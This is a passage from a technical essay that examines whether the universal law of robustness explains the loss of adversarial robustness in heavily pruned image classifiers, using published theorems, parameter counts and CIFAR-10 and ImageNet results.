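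Kim and colleagues also prove that the first hidden layer needs at least ρ² · min(n − 1, d) units. Their example has one point at the origin and one at distance 1 along each axis. The axis points all have the same label, and the origin has a different one. A first layer with m units reduces d coordinates to m numbers, so its output doesn't change when the input moves in any of the remaining d − m directions. At least one axis point is within √(m/d) of an input that gives the same first-layer output as the origin. If ρ exceeds √(m/d), the balls around that axis point and the origin contain two inputs that have the same first-layer output but need different labels. Later layers receive the same values for both inputs and can't separate them, so m must be at least ρ²d.

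Their parameter count includes weights set to zero, so unstructured pruning doesn't change it, but removing whole filters does. The argument about the first layer still works after unstructured pruning if m is the number of linearly independent rows left in its weight matrix. But ρ²d independent rows can have as few as ρ²d nonzero weights, one in each row.

This requirement is mild on CIFAR-10. Huster and colleagues found an ℓ∞ separation of at least 0.392 for 95% of images. For those images, a budget of 8/255 gives ρ of at most about 0.16, so the requirement is at most about 79 units (0.16² × 3,072). A single convolutional filter produces 1,024 outputs on a 32-by-32 image. The other 5% of images have smaller separations and therefore larger values of ρ, but for most images the theorem gives no reason to expect a sparse first layer to destroy robustness.

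*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) counts only nonzero connections, so its results apply directly to sparse networks. It proves that about nd connections, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to fit any well-separated dataset robustly when ρ is below 1/2. Its lower bound is only of order √(nd), which Kim and colleagues found to hold when ρ is close to 1. In the example with 10,000 points, nd is a million and √(nd) is 1,000. A sparse network with far fewer than nd weights may therefore still be large enough to fit its training set robustly.

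### Robust accuracy on new data

The theorems about fitting a training set don't guarantee robustness on new inputs. The inequality of More and colleagues also covers functions that don't fit every label exactly. If the ordinary training error is at most σ² − ε and the attacker can move an input by a distance r, the squared error under attack is higher on new data than on the training set by at least

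σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lr)².

With the annotator's labels, a training error of 0.18, L = 1 and r = 0.1, this gap is at least 0.085. To turn this gap into a bound on L, they use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. The largest error within a ball around an input occurs where the function is highest or lowest, and these values change at a rate of at most L as the centre of the ball moves. The attack therefore increases the bound on the complexity by only a constant factor, and L must still be of order n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues found without an attack. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so pruning affects it only by changing L or the training error.

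Li and colleagues did bound the number of parameters, and for robust accuracy on new data the requirement can be exponential in d. If two classes are at least 2ε apart, a smooth and robust classifier always exists. It compares an input's distances to the two classes:

f(x) = (distance to B − distance to A) / (distance to A + distance to B).

This function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε and makes no mistakes under perturbations up to ε. But Li and colleagues proved that, for some data distributions, a network needs exponentially many parameters to represent such a function, even if a plane separates the classes and the perturbations are arbitrarily small.

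For example, suppose each data point lies near a different position on a grid in a flat plane with d − 1 dimensions, with six positions along each axis. Points labelled +1 are slightly above the plane and points labelled −1 are slightly below it, so the plane separates the classes and d + 1 parameters are enough for perfect clean accuracy. But if the attacker can push every point back onto the plane, a robust classifier has to give the right label at all 6^(d−1) grid positions. A network with p parameters has a VC dimension of at most about p², so an architecture that can handle every labelling needs at least about 6^((d−1)/2) parameters. That is about 60 million for d = 21 and nearly 4 × 10^15 for d = 41.

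If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues' upper and lower bounds are still exponential, but in the dimension of that surface. Li and colleagues conjecture that robust test accuracy is low because practical networks can't represent robust classifiers, not because training algorithms are poor. However, Bartoldson and colleagues beat a larger network by training a smaller one on more images, so the number of parameters wasn't the only limit on CIFAR-10.

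The exponential bound also explains little about how pruning affects robustness. If a dense network is already far below the required size, so is every sparse network cut from it, and the theorem predicts poor robust generalisation for both. It might explain why large dense networks still fail under attack, but it doesn't predict a collapse between 90% and 99% sparsity.

### When more parameters don't help

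A larger network can compute any function a smaller one can, with its extra weights set to zero, and the same is true of a dense network and its pruned versions. Adding parameters therefore never lowers the best achievable robustness. It can reduce robustness only by changing which function training produces, so a theorem showing such a reduction must specify the training method.

Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a sufficiently wide network comes close to the lowest robust training loss available near its starting weights, at least against the attack used in training. For deep networks, the theorem assumes a width of at least order d², which on CIFAR-10 is more than nine million units per layer, ignoring constant factors. Practical networks are much narrower, so the theorem doesn't explain how they succeed. It also doesn't show that narrower networks must fail, because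 it proves only that great width is sufficient.

Adding parameters may not improve robustness in random-features models, which train only their output layer. In *The Curse of Overparametrization in Adversarial Training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) analysed regression with these models as the numbers of samples, dimensions and parameters grew in proportion. They found that a large excess of parameters can worsen robust performance on new data, even with adversarial training. Bombari and colleagues found that such models don't become robust at any size, but, as Peter notes, this result depends on their particular high-dimensional setting and measure of sensitivity.

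These negative results don't apply directly to most pruned networks, because fine-tuning normally adjusts the surviving weights in every layer. They apply more closely to a sparse network whose hidden weights stay at their random initial values. Such a network might gain little robustness from more fixed weights but a lot from training the ones it has.

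## Do pruned networks have fewer parameters than the law requires?

The universal law implies that a network needs on the order of nd parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly. At 99% sparsity, image classifiers almost always have fewer. Whether the dense networks they were pruned from have enough parameters depends mainly on how d is defined. If d is the number of pixel values, even the dense networks have too few. If d is the number of directions in which images actually vary, most dense networks have more than enough.

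A pruned network also differs from an ordinary small one because pruning selects its mask from a vast number of possibilities, usually using the training data. That choice could in principle substitute for extra parameters.

### How much a large parent can add

Bubeck and Sellke deal with this possibility in a second clause of their theorem. Suppose that at most s of the p weights are nonzero, in any positions. Then every function with a training error of at most σ² − ε satisfies

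L ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √( nd / (s · log(pM) + log(4/δ)) ), with M = 1 + 60WJ/ε.

As before, W is the range of the weights, J is the largest change in output per unit change in the weights, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The term s · log(pM) would be p · log M for a dense network. Pruning therefore replaces the number of weights in the parent, p, with the number of surviving weights, s, and the parent's size matters only through its logarithm.

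The proof adds one step to the counting argument for dense networks. For a single mask, every possible setting of the s surviving weights is close to one on a list of at most M^s settings. There are at most p^s masks, so a list covering all of them has at most (pM)^s entries, and the logarithm of that number is s · log(pM). The bound holds for all masks at once, so it covers the mask that a pruning method picks, even if that choice depends on every training image.

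The count of p^s masks is an overestimate. The true number is at most (ep/s)^s, so choosing the mask adds at most ln(ep/s) for each surviving weight. At 99% sparsity this is 1 + ln 100 = 5.6, the earlier figure, whereas the p^s count gives ln p, which is 16.5 for VGG16. The value of a 32-bit weight contributes 22.2, so choosing the mask increases the total by at most about a quarter, as if the sparse VGG16 had 192,000 weights instead of 153,000.

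Pruning from a larger parent network barely changes this. If the parent had 100 times as many weights and the same number survived, the mask would add another 4.6 per surviving weight. The parent would need more than 10^400 weights for the mask alone to supply the 150 million parameters that the law requires for CIFAR-10 based on pixel count.

Bubeck and Sellke draw the same conclusion about distillation, which trains a small network to copy the outputs of a large one. The small network can gain at most a logarithmic factor from the size of the large one, so distillation doesn't get around the law unless the large network is exponentially large. A small network whose connections are fixed in advance gains nothing, because the bound already covers every function it can compute.

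The second clause assumes the worst case, in which the mask holds as much information about the data as it possibly can. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, count only the information it does hold. Their effective parameter count is

p_eff = I(mask; data) + (average number of surviving weights) · log₂ M,

where I is the mutual information in bits. A random mask has no information about the data, so the pruned network counts as an ordinary small one. A mask found by training can have up to about 8.1 bits per surviving weight at 99% sparsity, which brings back the worst case. Unlike the original law, this version covers only the function that a given training procedure produces, and the slope it guarantees shrinks quickly as the accepted chance of failure falls.

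Kumar and colleagues use the effective parameter count to explain why pruning before training works worse than pruning afterwards. They trained small sparse networks on data with random labels or added noise and measured how much of the training set each could memorise. At the same sparsity, networks whose masks came from repeated training and magnitude pruning memorised more than networks pruned at initialisation. But the networks with masks found by training may also have been easier to train, so the gap doesn't necessarily come from information in the mask.

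The choice of mask seems to matter more than its information content can explain. Sehwag and colleagues compared three VGG16 networks at 99% sparsity, each with 153,000 weights. Robust accuracy was 24.6% when the network was trained from scratch, 34.1% after magnitude pruning, and 41.7% with HYDRA. A quarter more parameters would lower the law's minimum slope by only about 11%.

The mask's share of the information could be larger if the weights hold less. Sehwag and colleagues found that rounding the weights of their pruned networks to 8 bits reduced clean and robust accuracy by less than half a point, even at 99% sparsity. At that sparsity, the mask can hold about 8 bits per surviving weight, about as much as the rounded weight itself. But the total of about 16 bits is only half of what a 32-bit weight could hold, so rounding gives the sparse network no advantage over the earlier count.

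### A smooth curve with no cliff

If the sparse network fits the training labels as closely as its parent, the law's minimum slope rises in inverse proportion to the square root of the fraction of weights kept. The last column of the table allows for the most the mask can add with 32-bit weights.

| Sparsity | Minimum slope, relative to the dense parent | With the largest allowance for the mask |
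|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 10 | 8.9 |
| 99.9% | 32 | 27 |

Every tenfold cut in the number of weights multiplies the minimum slope by about 3.2, with no sudden jump at any sparsity. But HYDRA's VGG16 lost 2.4 points of robust accuracy between the dense network and 90% sparsity, and another 7.8 between 90% and 99%, although both steps are tenfold cuts. With magnitude pruning, the losses were 4.2 and 13.6 points.

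These results don't contradict the law, which gives only a lower bound on steepness and doesn't predict a sudden collapse. A dense network may be much steeper than the bound requires, so it could lose many weights before the bound forces it to become steeper. Robust accuracy can also fall suddenly while slopes rise gradually, because a picture counts as robust until its safe radius drops below the attacker's budget, and many pictures may reach that point together.

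If lack of capacity causes the collapse, the law predicts how the number of weights below which robustness collapses should depend on the size of the training set and the label noise. For a network that fits every label, ε = σ², and the bound becomes L ≥ C · σ · √(nd/s). To keep the minimum slope the same, s must grow in proportion to σ²nd. If robustness collapses at 1% of the weights with the full training set, it should collapse at about 0.25% with a quarter of the images. If the annotator flips one label in 20 instead of one in 10, σ² falls from 0.36 to 0.19, so about half as many weights should be enough to avoid the collapse.

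Sehwag and colleagues provide a rough version of this test. Besides the VGG16 trained with 500,000 extra images, they pruned one trained with the older method of Mądry and colleagues, which uses no extra images. Its robust accuracy was 44.2% when dense, 45.1% at 90% sparsity, 44.7% at 95% and 37.9% at 99%. It therefore lost nothing up to 95% sparsity and 14% of its dense accuracy at 99%, while the network trained with extra images lost 5%, 6% and 20% of its dense accuracy at the same sparsities.

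The network trained on more images declined earlier, as the law predicts. But by interpolation, it would lose 14% at about 98% sparsity, where it has only about twice as many weights as the other network had at the same loss, despite training on 11 times as many images. Clean accuracy showed the opposite pattern, falling by 25% of its dense score without the extra images and by 11% with them. The training methods also differed, so this comparison is weak evidence.

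Strictly, the law may not predict any shift here. A classifier labeled the extra images, and once that classifier is fixed, each image determines its label, so the label has no noise in the theorem's sense even when it is wrong. Adding these images multiplies n by 11 and divides the average σ² by 11, which leaves σ²nd unchanged. The required number of parameters grows only if σ² also includes the classifier's mistakes.

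Another theoretical argument is that pruning should make networks smoother. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) starts from a relation between the weights and the local Lipschitz constant, which implies that smaller weight matrices should make a network more robust. Stronger pruning made the matrices smaller, but robustness dropped dramatically. The paper attributes the drop to ill-conditioned matrices, which stretch some directions far more than others. The prediction that pruning makes networks smoother is compatible with the universal law, which requires only networks that fit noise to be steep. A heavily pruned network may become smooth because it no longer fits its training data.

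### How many dimensions do pictures have?

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, but neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and few combinations of values look like a photograph, so the pictures may have a lower effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke prove the law with an effective dimension in place of d only for data on surfaces that curve enough in every direction, as a sphere does. Nobody knows whether real pictures lie on such a surface.

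*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates the dimension of several datasets from the distances between similar pictures. In a space with m dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^m. When m is large, a picture's nearest neighbours are therefore all at nearly the same distance, so the spread of those distances gives an estimate of m. Using 3 to 20 neighbours, the paper obtains 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet.

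These figures are probably too low. Pope and colleagues tested the method on pictures of dogs generated by a network, whose output can have no more dimensions than the number of free inputs they chose. The estimates were near 10 with ten free inputs but levelled off at around 30 with 64 or 128, so an estimate of 26 could come from data with many more dimensions. They also added 256-dimensional noise to CIFAR-10, which guarantees at least 256 dimensions, but the method estimated only 20 to 28. Other estimators applied to the original CIFAR-10 pictures gave values from 7 to 96.

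Methods based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, give much higher values. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) make many slightly noisy copies of a picture and record the direction in which the model would move each one. These directions are nearly perpendicular to the surface on which the data lie. The number of pixels minus the number of independent directions gives the dimension of the surface. For spheres with 10 and 50 dimensions, the method returned 11 and 51.

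*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that, on MNIST, this approach gives 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) obtained an average of about 130 with another diffusion-based method, ten times the highest estimate of Pope and colleagues. It doesn't give a comparable figure for CIFAR-10, because its automatic procedure stopped producing sensible values with the more powerful networks needed for complex pictures. If the same factor of ten applied to CIFAR-10, it would have about 260 dimensions, but this is a guess.

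The dimension in the law also depends on the scale of the data. Bubeck and Sellke point out that data on a sphere of radius r, with r below 1, behave as if they had d/r² dimensions. On a sphere half as large, a function with the same Lipschitz constant can vary only half as much, which has the same effect as quadrupling the dimension. If the pictures of each class form a compact cluster, the dimension to use in the law may therefore be several times the number of directions in which the pictures vary.

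### Weights per training image on CIFAR-10

With n = 50,000 training images and d = 3,072 pixel values, nd is about 150 million. If d is 13 to 26 dimensions instead, nd is between 650,000 and 1.3 million. In either case, a network has fewer than nd parameters when it has fewer than d weights per training image.

The table does this for the two networks that Sehwag and colleagues pruned with HYDRA. They trained both with the 500,000 extra images, so the last column is based on 550,000 images.

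| Network | Weights | Robust accuracy | Weights per original image | Weights per image, extras included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, dense | 15.3 million | 51.9% | 306 | 28 |
| VGG16, 90% sparse | 1.53 million | 49.5% | 31 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, 95% sparse | 765,000 | 48.7% | 15 | 1.4 |
| VGG16, 99% sparse | 153,000 | 41.7% | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| WideResNet-28-4, dense | 6.11 million | 57.2% | 122 | 11 |
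| WideResNet-28-4, 90% sparse | 611,000 | 55.2% | 12 | 1.1 |
| WideResNet-28-4, 95% sparse | 306,000 | 54.2% | 6.1 | 0.56 |
| WideResNet-28-4, 99% sparse | 61,000 | 47.3% | 1.2 | 0.11 |

When the requirement is calculated from the pixel count, every network in the table has too few parameters. The dense VGG16 has a tenth of the required number and the dense WideResNet a twenty-fifth, yet the WideResNet is the most robust network in the table. Because both networks are below the threshold even before pruning, the threshold alone can't explain why robustness falls between 90% and 99% sparsity.

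An effective dimension of 13 to 26 fits VGG16 better if only the original images count. The dense and 90% sparse networks are then above the threshold, the 95% sparse network is within the uncertain range, and the 99% sparse network is clearly below. The threshold is roughly where VGG16 loses robustness. The WideResNet fits less well, because at 95% sparsity it has at most half the required weights but has lost only three points of robust accuracy.

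If the extra images are counted, the VGG16 results no longer agree with the law either. The dense VGG16 barely reaches the threshold, and all the pruned versions fall far below it. The dense WideResNet also has fewer weights than the law requires. At 99% sparsity, the WideResNet has one weight for every nine training images and still has 47.3% robust accuracy.

Later work used many more images. At the top of the ranges Bartoldson and colleagues tested, there are only about three parameters per image, although their experiments produced some of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks known in 2024.

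Very small networks can have verified robustness as well. Sehwag and colleagues trained CNN-small, which has 210,000 parameters, with CROWN-IBP and got a verified accuracy of 42.0% at a budget of 2/255. When they used HYDRA to prune 95% of the weights, about 10,500 remained, or one for every five training images, and verified accuracy was still 40.0%. At 99% sparsity, with about 2,100 weights, it was 29.5%. Networks this small almost certainly can't fit noise in 50,000 labels, in which case the law doesn't apply to them. So having fewer than nd parameters doesn't on its own make a network fragile.

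### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke describe their own comparison with real networks as highly speculative. For MNIST, they assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts nd between about one million and ten million. In Mądry and colleagues' capacity experiment, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million.

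They consider their prediction far more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per training example. That is true of the network with three million parameters, which falls inside the predicted range. But the jump at 200,000 parameters is closer to the classical rule. It is 3.3 times the number of training images (60,000), while the lowest value of nd (900,000) is 4.5 times as large as the jump's 200,000. The comparison also uses robust test accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm, whereas the theorem is about training error and slopes in the ℓ2 norm.

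For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke multiplied the 14 million images by an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the 200,000 pixel values in each image, and concluded that a good robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained robustly on ImageNet until then had between 100 million and one billion, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

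However, researchers usually train on a subset of about 1.28 million images. If the effective dimension is 40, close to the upper estimate of Pope and colleagues, nd is only 51 million, about 200 to 2,000 times below the original estimate. Most of the change comes from the dimension. Networks with 100 million parameters would then exceed the requirement, so a lack of parameters could not explain their weak robustness. If the true dimension were ten times higher, the requirement would rise to about 510 million, in the middle of the range that Bubeck and Sellke gave for existing networks.

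ResNet50 has 25.5 million parameters, or 20 per training image. With 40 dimensions, that is half of what the law requires, so the network is below the threshold even before pruning. Pruning leaves one weight per image at 95% sparsity and one for every five images at 99%. HYDRA's robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 fell from 32.0% for the dense network to 21.4% at 95% sparsity and 13.0% at 99%. ResNet50 loses robustness at much lower sparsity than the CIFAR-10 networks do.

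### How noise changes the requirement

The requirement of nd parameters assumes a noise level σ² near 1, as when labels are coin tosses. The requirement is proportional to σ²nd, so cleaner labels lower it. If 2% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, σ² is about 0.08, and the requirement falls to a twelfth of nd. For MNIST, it would then be between about 70,000 and 720,000 parameters, a range that does include the jump at 200,000.

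The next table shows which of the eight CIFAR-10 networks have fewer than σ²nd weights, where n is the 50,000 original images and constants and logarithms are ignored. The noise levels are illustrative because CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

| Effective dimension | Too few weights if σ² = 1 | Too few weights if σ² = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (pixel values) | All eight | All except the dense VGG16 |
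| 260 (ten times the upper estimate) | All except the dense VGG16 | VGG16 at 95% and 99%; WideResNet at 90%, 95% and 99% |
| 26 (upper estimate) | VGG16 at 95% and 99%; WideResNet at 90%, 95% and 99% | WideResNet at 99% |

At 99% sparsity, the WideResNet has fewer weights than the law requires in every case, and VGG16 does in all but one. The networks at 90% and 95% sparsity, and the original unpruned networks, may have enough or too few, depending on values that nobody has measured well.

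The proven constants don't settle whether pruned networks have fewer parameters than the law requires. One condition of Bubeck and Sellke's theorem is that nε² must be at least 10,000 · k · log(8k/δ), where k is the number of clusters in the data. With one cluster and 95% confidence, the right side is about 50,800, so CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are slightly too few even if ε is 1, its maximum. Kumar and colleagues replace the 10,000 with 512, and CIFAR-10 then meets the condition for one cluster if ε is at least 0.23. But the constants in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) are too weak to require more than a trivial slope for Gaussian data until the dimension exceeds about 500. For an effective dimension of 26, they rule out none of the eight networks.

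Ranking the sparse networks by their number of weights also gives the wrong order for robustness. At 99% sparsity, the WideResNet is further below the requirement than VGG16, with 61,000 weights compared to 153,000, but its robust accuracy is 5.6 points higher.

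## Do pruned networks fit their training data closely enough for the law to apply?

The universal law applies only to functions whose training error is below the noise level. A network with too few parameters can therefore stay smooth if it fits its training labels less closely. Heavily pruned networks probably fit too loosely for the law to apply, although the evidence is indirect.

### The condition on fit

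The law can explain the loss of robustness in a pruned network only if four things are true:

1. The training labels contain noise.
2. The network's training error is below the noise level.
3. The network has far fewer than nd parameters.
4. The steep parts of its function lie where an attacker can reach them from ordinary pictures.

The first three imply a large Lipschitz constant, and the fourth means an attacker can exploit the steep slopes. If the second is false, the law sets no minimum slope, no matter how few weights remain.

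A network can ignore the noise without losing accuracy. In the annotator's dataset, a network that answers +0.8 for every cat and −0.8 for every dog classifies every animal correctly without fitting any of the mistakes. Pruning lowers clean accuracy only when the network also fails to learn part of the underlying pattern.

The noise level σ² of real images is open to interpretation. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treat it as the difficult part of the task, measured by the clean test error of reasonably good models, which is a couple of percent on MNIST. By the same measure, it is about 5% on CIFAR-10, where the wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained on unmodified images misclassified 4.8% of test images. A CIFAR-10 network would then meet the condition if it misclassified fewer than about 5% of its unmodified training images. This is only a rough guide, because it compares error rates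 instead of squared errors.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Dense networks can fit their training data closely enough to meet the condition, but in adversarial training a close fit often comes with lower robustness on new pictures. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Robust test accuracy at 8/255 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and then fell to 48.6%, while robust training error kept falling. Clean test accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%.

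Robust accuracy also fell between its peak and the end of training on other datasets. It dropped from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN, from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255.

The most effective remedy was to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version of a ResNet-18 that was most robust on them. That version reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best version at any point in training. Penalizing large weights and altering the training images in two ways did no better. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images raised robust accuracy much further, to 59.8%.

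Bubeck and Sellke think the results of Rice and colleagues confirm that stopping training at the noise level can remove the law's requirement for a large network. However, Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point by robust accuracy on held-out pictures, not by comparing training error with a noise level. Wider networks also remained more robust when training stopped at the best point. If networks needed to be large only to fit noise smoothly, early stopping should have removed the advantage of width.

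### How closely sparse networks fit

*Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that sparsity reduces robust overfitting. They trained sparse and dense versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and reported the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy. The robust training accuracy in the table below is this gap plus the final robust test accuracy, assuming the gap was measured at the end of training. The sparse networks use magnitude pruning.

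| Sparsity | Best robust test accuracy | Final robust test accuracy | Final robust training accuracy | Final clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.1% | 43.6% | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 45.0% | 73.4% | 82.4% |
| 90% | 49.3% | 46.1% | 65.2% | 81.0% |
| 95% | 47.1% | 46.2% | 58.2% | 79.4% |

At 95% sparsity, the network's robust training accuracy was 24 percentage points lower than the dense network's. It also barely overfitted, since its robust test accuracy ended less than a percentage point below its peak. Whether pruning seems to help or harm therefore depends on when training stops. The sparse networks were more robust than the dense one at the end of training, but less robust when each network is compared at its peak.

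The number of weights doesn't fully determine the fit. Across ten ways of building a network with 5% of the dense network's weights, robust training accuracy ranged from 52% to 62%. A small dense network was near the bottom of this range, and Flying Bird, the method that prunes and regrows weights during training, was at the top.

The results for small dense networks also seem to contradict those of Rice and colleagues, who found robust overfitting at every width they tried. Chen and colleagues' small dense network, with 5% of the full-sized network's weights, lost only 1.4 points of robust accuracy after its peak, while the full-sized network lost 7.5. The small network withstood attacks on only about half of its training pictures, so it may have been too small to overfit much.

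The law concerns errors on unmodified training pictures, which are less frequent than errors under attack. Their frequency can be estimated from another experiment, in which Chen and colleagues tested their networks on perturbed pictures computed on a separate network. This attack lowered test accuracy by less than 1.5 points, so accuracy on the perturbed training pictures should be close to clean training accuracy. The same addition as before gives a training error of about 1.5% for the dense network and between 4% and 7% for three networks at 80% sparsity. On CIFAR-100, the error rises from about 2% to between 14% and 21%.

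With a noise level of 5% for CIFAR-10, the dense network meets the condition, and the networks at 80% sparsity are close to the limit. At 99% sparsity, the condition almost certainly fails. Sehwag and colleagues pruned VGG16 networks to that level, and clean test accuracy was 63.2% with magnitude pruning and 73.2% with HYDRA. At 80% sparsity, clean accuracy was 12 to 14 points higher on training pictures than on test pictures, and this gap should be smaller at 99%. Even with a 14-point gap, the two VGG16 networks would misclassify about 23% and 13% of their training pictures, well above 5%, so the law probably sets no minimum slope for either network.

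These networks may still fit poorly because they lack capacity. But when a network misclassifies a quarter of its training pictures, what it failed to learn includes much more than the noise, and the universal law doesn't set a minimum number of parameters for learning the part that isn't noise. Theorems about representing robust classifiers, such as those of Li and colleagues, are more relevant to that failure.

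Robust overfitting is another possible explanation for a result that seemed to support the law. Sehwag and colleagues found that a VGG16 trained without extra images kept its robust accuracy up to a higher sparsity than one trained with them. Rice and colleagues saw no severe robust overfitting when they added 500,000 extra images, so the dense network trained without extra images may have overfitted. Pruning could then have undone some of the damage from overfitting, which would hide the robust accuracy lost to pruning itself.

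### Can a larger network fit noise safely?

Under the universal law, a large enough network might fit noise and remain robust. But Peng and Yang (2026) proved in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that when the task is to predict a number instead of a class, fitting noise harms robustness in a way that no increase in size can remove.

In their setting, each training value Y_i is the value of an unknown smooth function at X_i plus random noise ξ_i. An estimate may miss each training value by at most δ, so δ = 0 means an exact fit. The attacker can move a new input by a distance of up to r. In the worst case over the unknown functions, the smallest achievable squared error under attack is, up to constant factors,

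r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)) + average of max (|ξ_i| − δ)₊².

β measures how smooth the unknown function is. The first term reflects how much that function can change over the distance r, and the second is the usual error from having only n samples. Both terms apply to every method. The third is the error added by fitting the training data closely. For each new input, it depends on the largest noise value among the training points within the attacker's reach. If that value exceeds δ, the error is the square of the difference. Otherwise it is zero.

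The third term comes from a simple attack. If a training point lies within a distance r of a new input, the attacker moves the input onto that point, where a closely fitted function returns the noisy training value. This term doesn't contain the number of parameters, so making the network larger doesn't prevent the attack.

Fitting the training data adds negligible error when δ exceeds a certain multiple of √(log n). The largest of n Gaussian noise values is about that size, so a function with such a loose fit can ignore almost all of the noise. With an exact fit, the added error depends on nr^d, which is roughly the number of training points within distance r of an input. If nr^d stays above a constant, the error doesn't shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, and it can eventually increase. In one simulation with r = 0.1, going from 80 to 300 samples raised the error of an exactly fitting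 method from 1.23 to 2.25, while the error of a method that smoothed over the noise fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

Peng and Yang also trained a neural network, without adversarial examples, to predict cars' fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its median test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Its error under attacks that could shift each input by 10% of its range more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04. The training set had 300 cars with two inputs each, so nd was 600. The network had three hidden layers and about 165,000 weights, or 275 times nd, but it still became fragile as training continued.

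If the 300 cars were spread evenly over the possible inputs, an attacker could reach about 12 of them from a typical test car. With seven inputs and the same budget, the attacker could reach about 0.004 cars on average. In the experiment with all the available inputs, fitting the training data closely did increase the error under attack less.

This simple attack probably explains little of the robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. Huster and colleagues found that the distance to the nearest picture with a different label is usually more than 12 times the common attack budget, so an attacker can rarely turn one picture into another with a different label. Peng and Yang conclude that networks that nearly interpolate their training data can't be robust, but their argument is much stronger for data with few dimensions than for images.

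For classification, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved a more favourable result in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*. Large networks can have almost no adversarial training error and still be robust on new data, provided that the data quality, the separation between classes and the perturbation size meet certain conditions. The necessary capacity depends on how smooth the target function is. The two results are compatible, because the extra penalty in regression comes entirely from noise in the training values.

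### Smaller weights and steeper slopes

Pruning lowers at least one upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. For a plain ReLU network, the constant is at most the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so setting a weight to zero can't increase it. The law also sets a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any function that fits noise, and that bound rises as weights are removed. If the lower bound exceeds the upper one, the network can't fit the noise.

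Suppose the weights in each layer follow a bell curve centred on zero. Removing the smallest 99% leaves about 8.5% of the sum of squares, so each layer's Frobenius norm falls to about 29% of the original. In a three-layer network, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of about 40, while the law's lower bound rises tenfold. If the dense network's upper bound was less than 400 times its lower bound, the pruned network can't fit the noise unless its remaining weights grow. They would have to become about 3.4 times larger just to restore the original upper bound.

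Fine-tuning can make the remaining weights larger, and batch normalisation can make this unnecessary by rescaling the signals after each layer. The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is also usually far above its true value, so a real network may be able to lose many weights before the two bounds meet. But as the number of weights approaches zero, the law's lower bound increases without limit. Unless the remaining weights or the rescaling factors keep growing, the fit must eventually get worse.

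Pruning can increase a layer's true slope, the most it stretches any input, even as the layer's Frobenius norm falls. Consider a layer that computes a + b and a − b from inputs a and b. It stretches every input by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Setting the weight of −1 to zero leaves a + b and a, which raises the largest stretch to about 1.62 while the Frobenius norm falls from 2 to about 1.73. Smaller norms after pruning therefore don't show that a network has become smoother.

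A tighter upper bound uses the product of the layers' largest stretches instead of their Frobenius norms. Bubeck and Sellke show that if this product, with any factor below 1 replaced by 1, is at most B, then the law's lower bound is of order √(nd/(p · log B)). If B is at most polynomial in n and d, this lower bound no longer falls in proportion to 1/√D as the number of layers D grows. So depth doesn't exempt a pruned network with small layer norms from the law, but fitting the training data less closely still can.

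### Distances to the decision boundary in pruned LeNets

In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued that moderate sparsity makes networks smoother and therefore more robust. They proved that if each weight is removed at random with the same probability, raising that probability lowers an upper bound on the expected steepest slope near any given picture. The theorem doesn't require the network to fit any data. With every weight removed, the slope is zero because the network gives every picture the same score. A smaller slope doesn't enlarge the safe radius if the margin shrinks in proportion.

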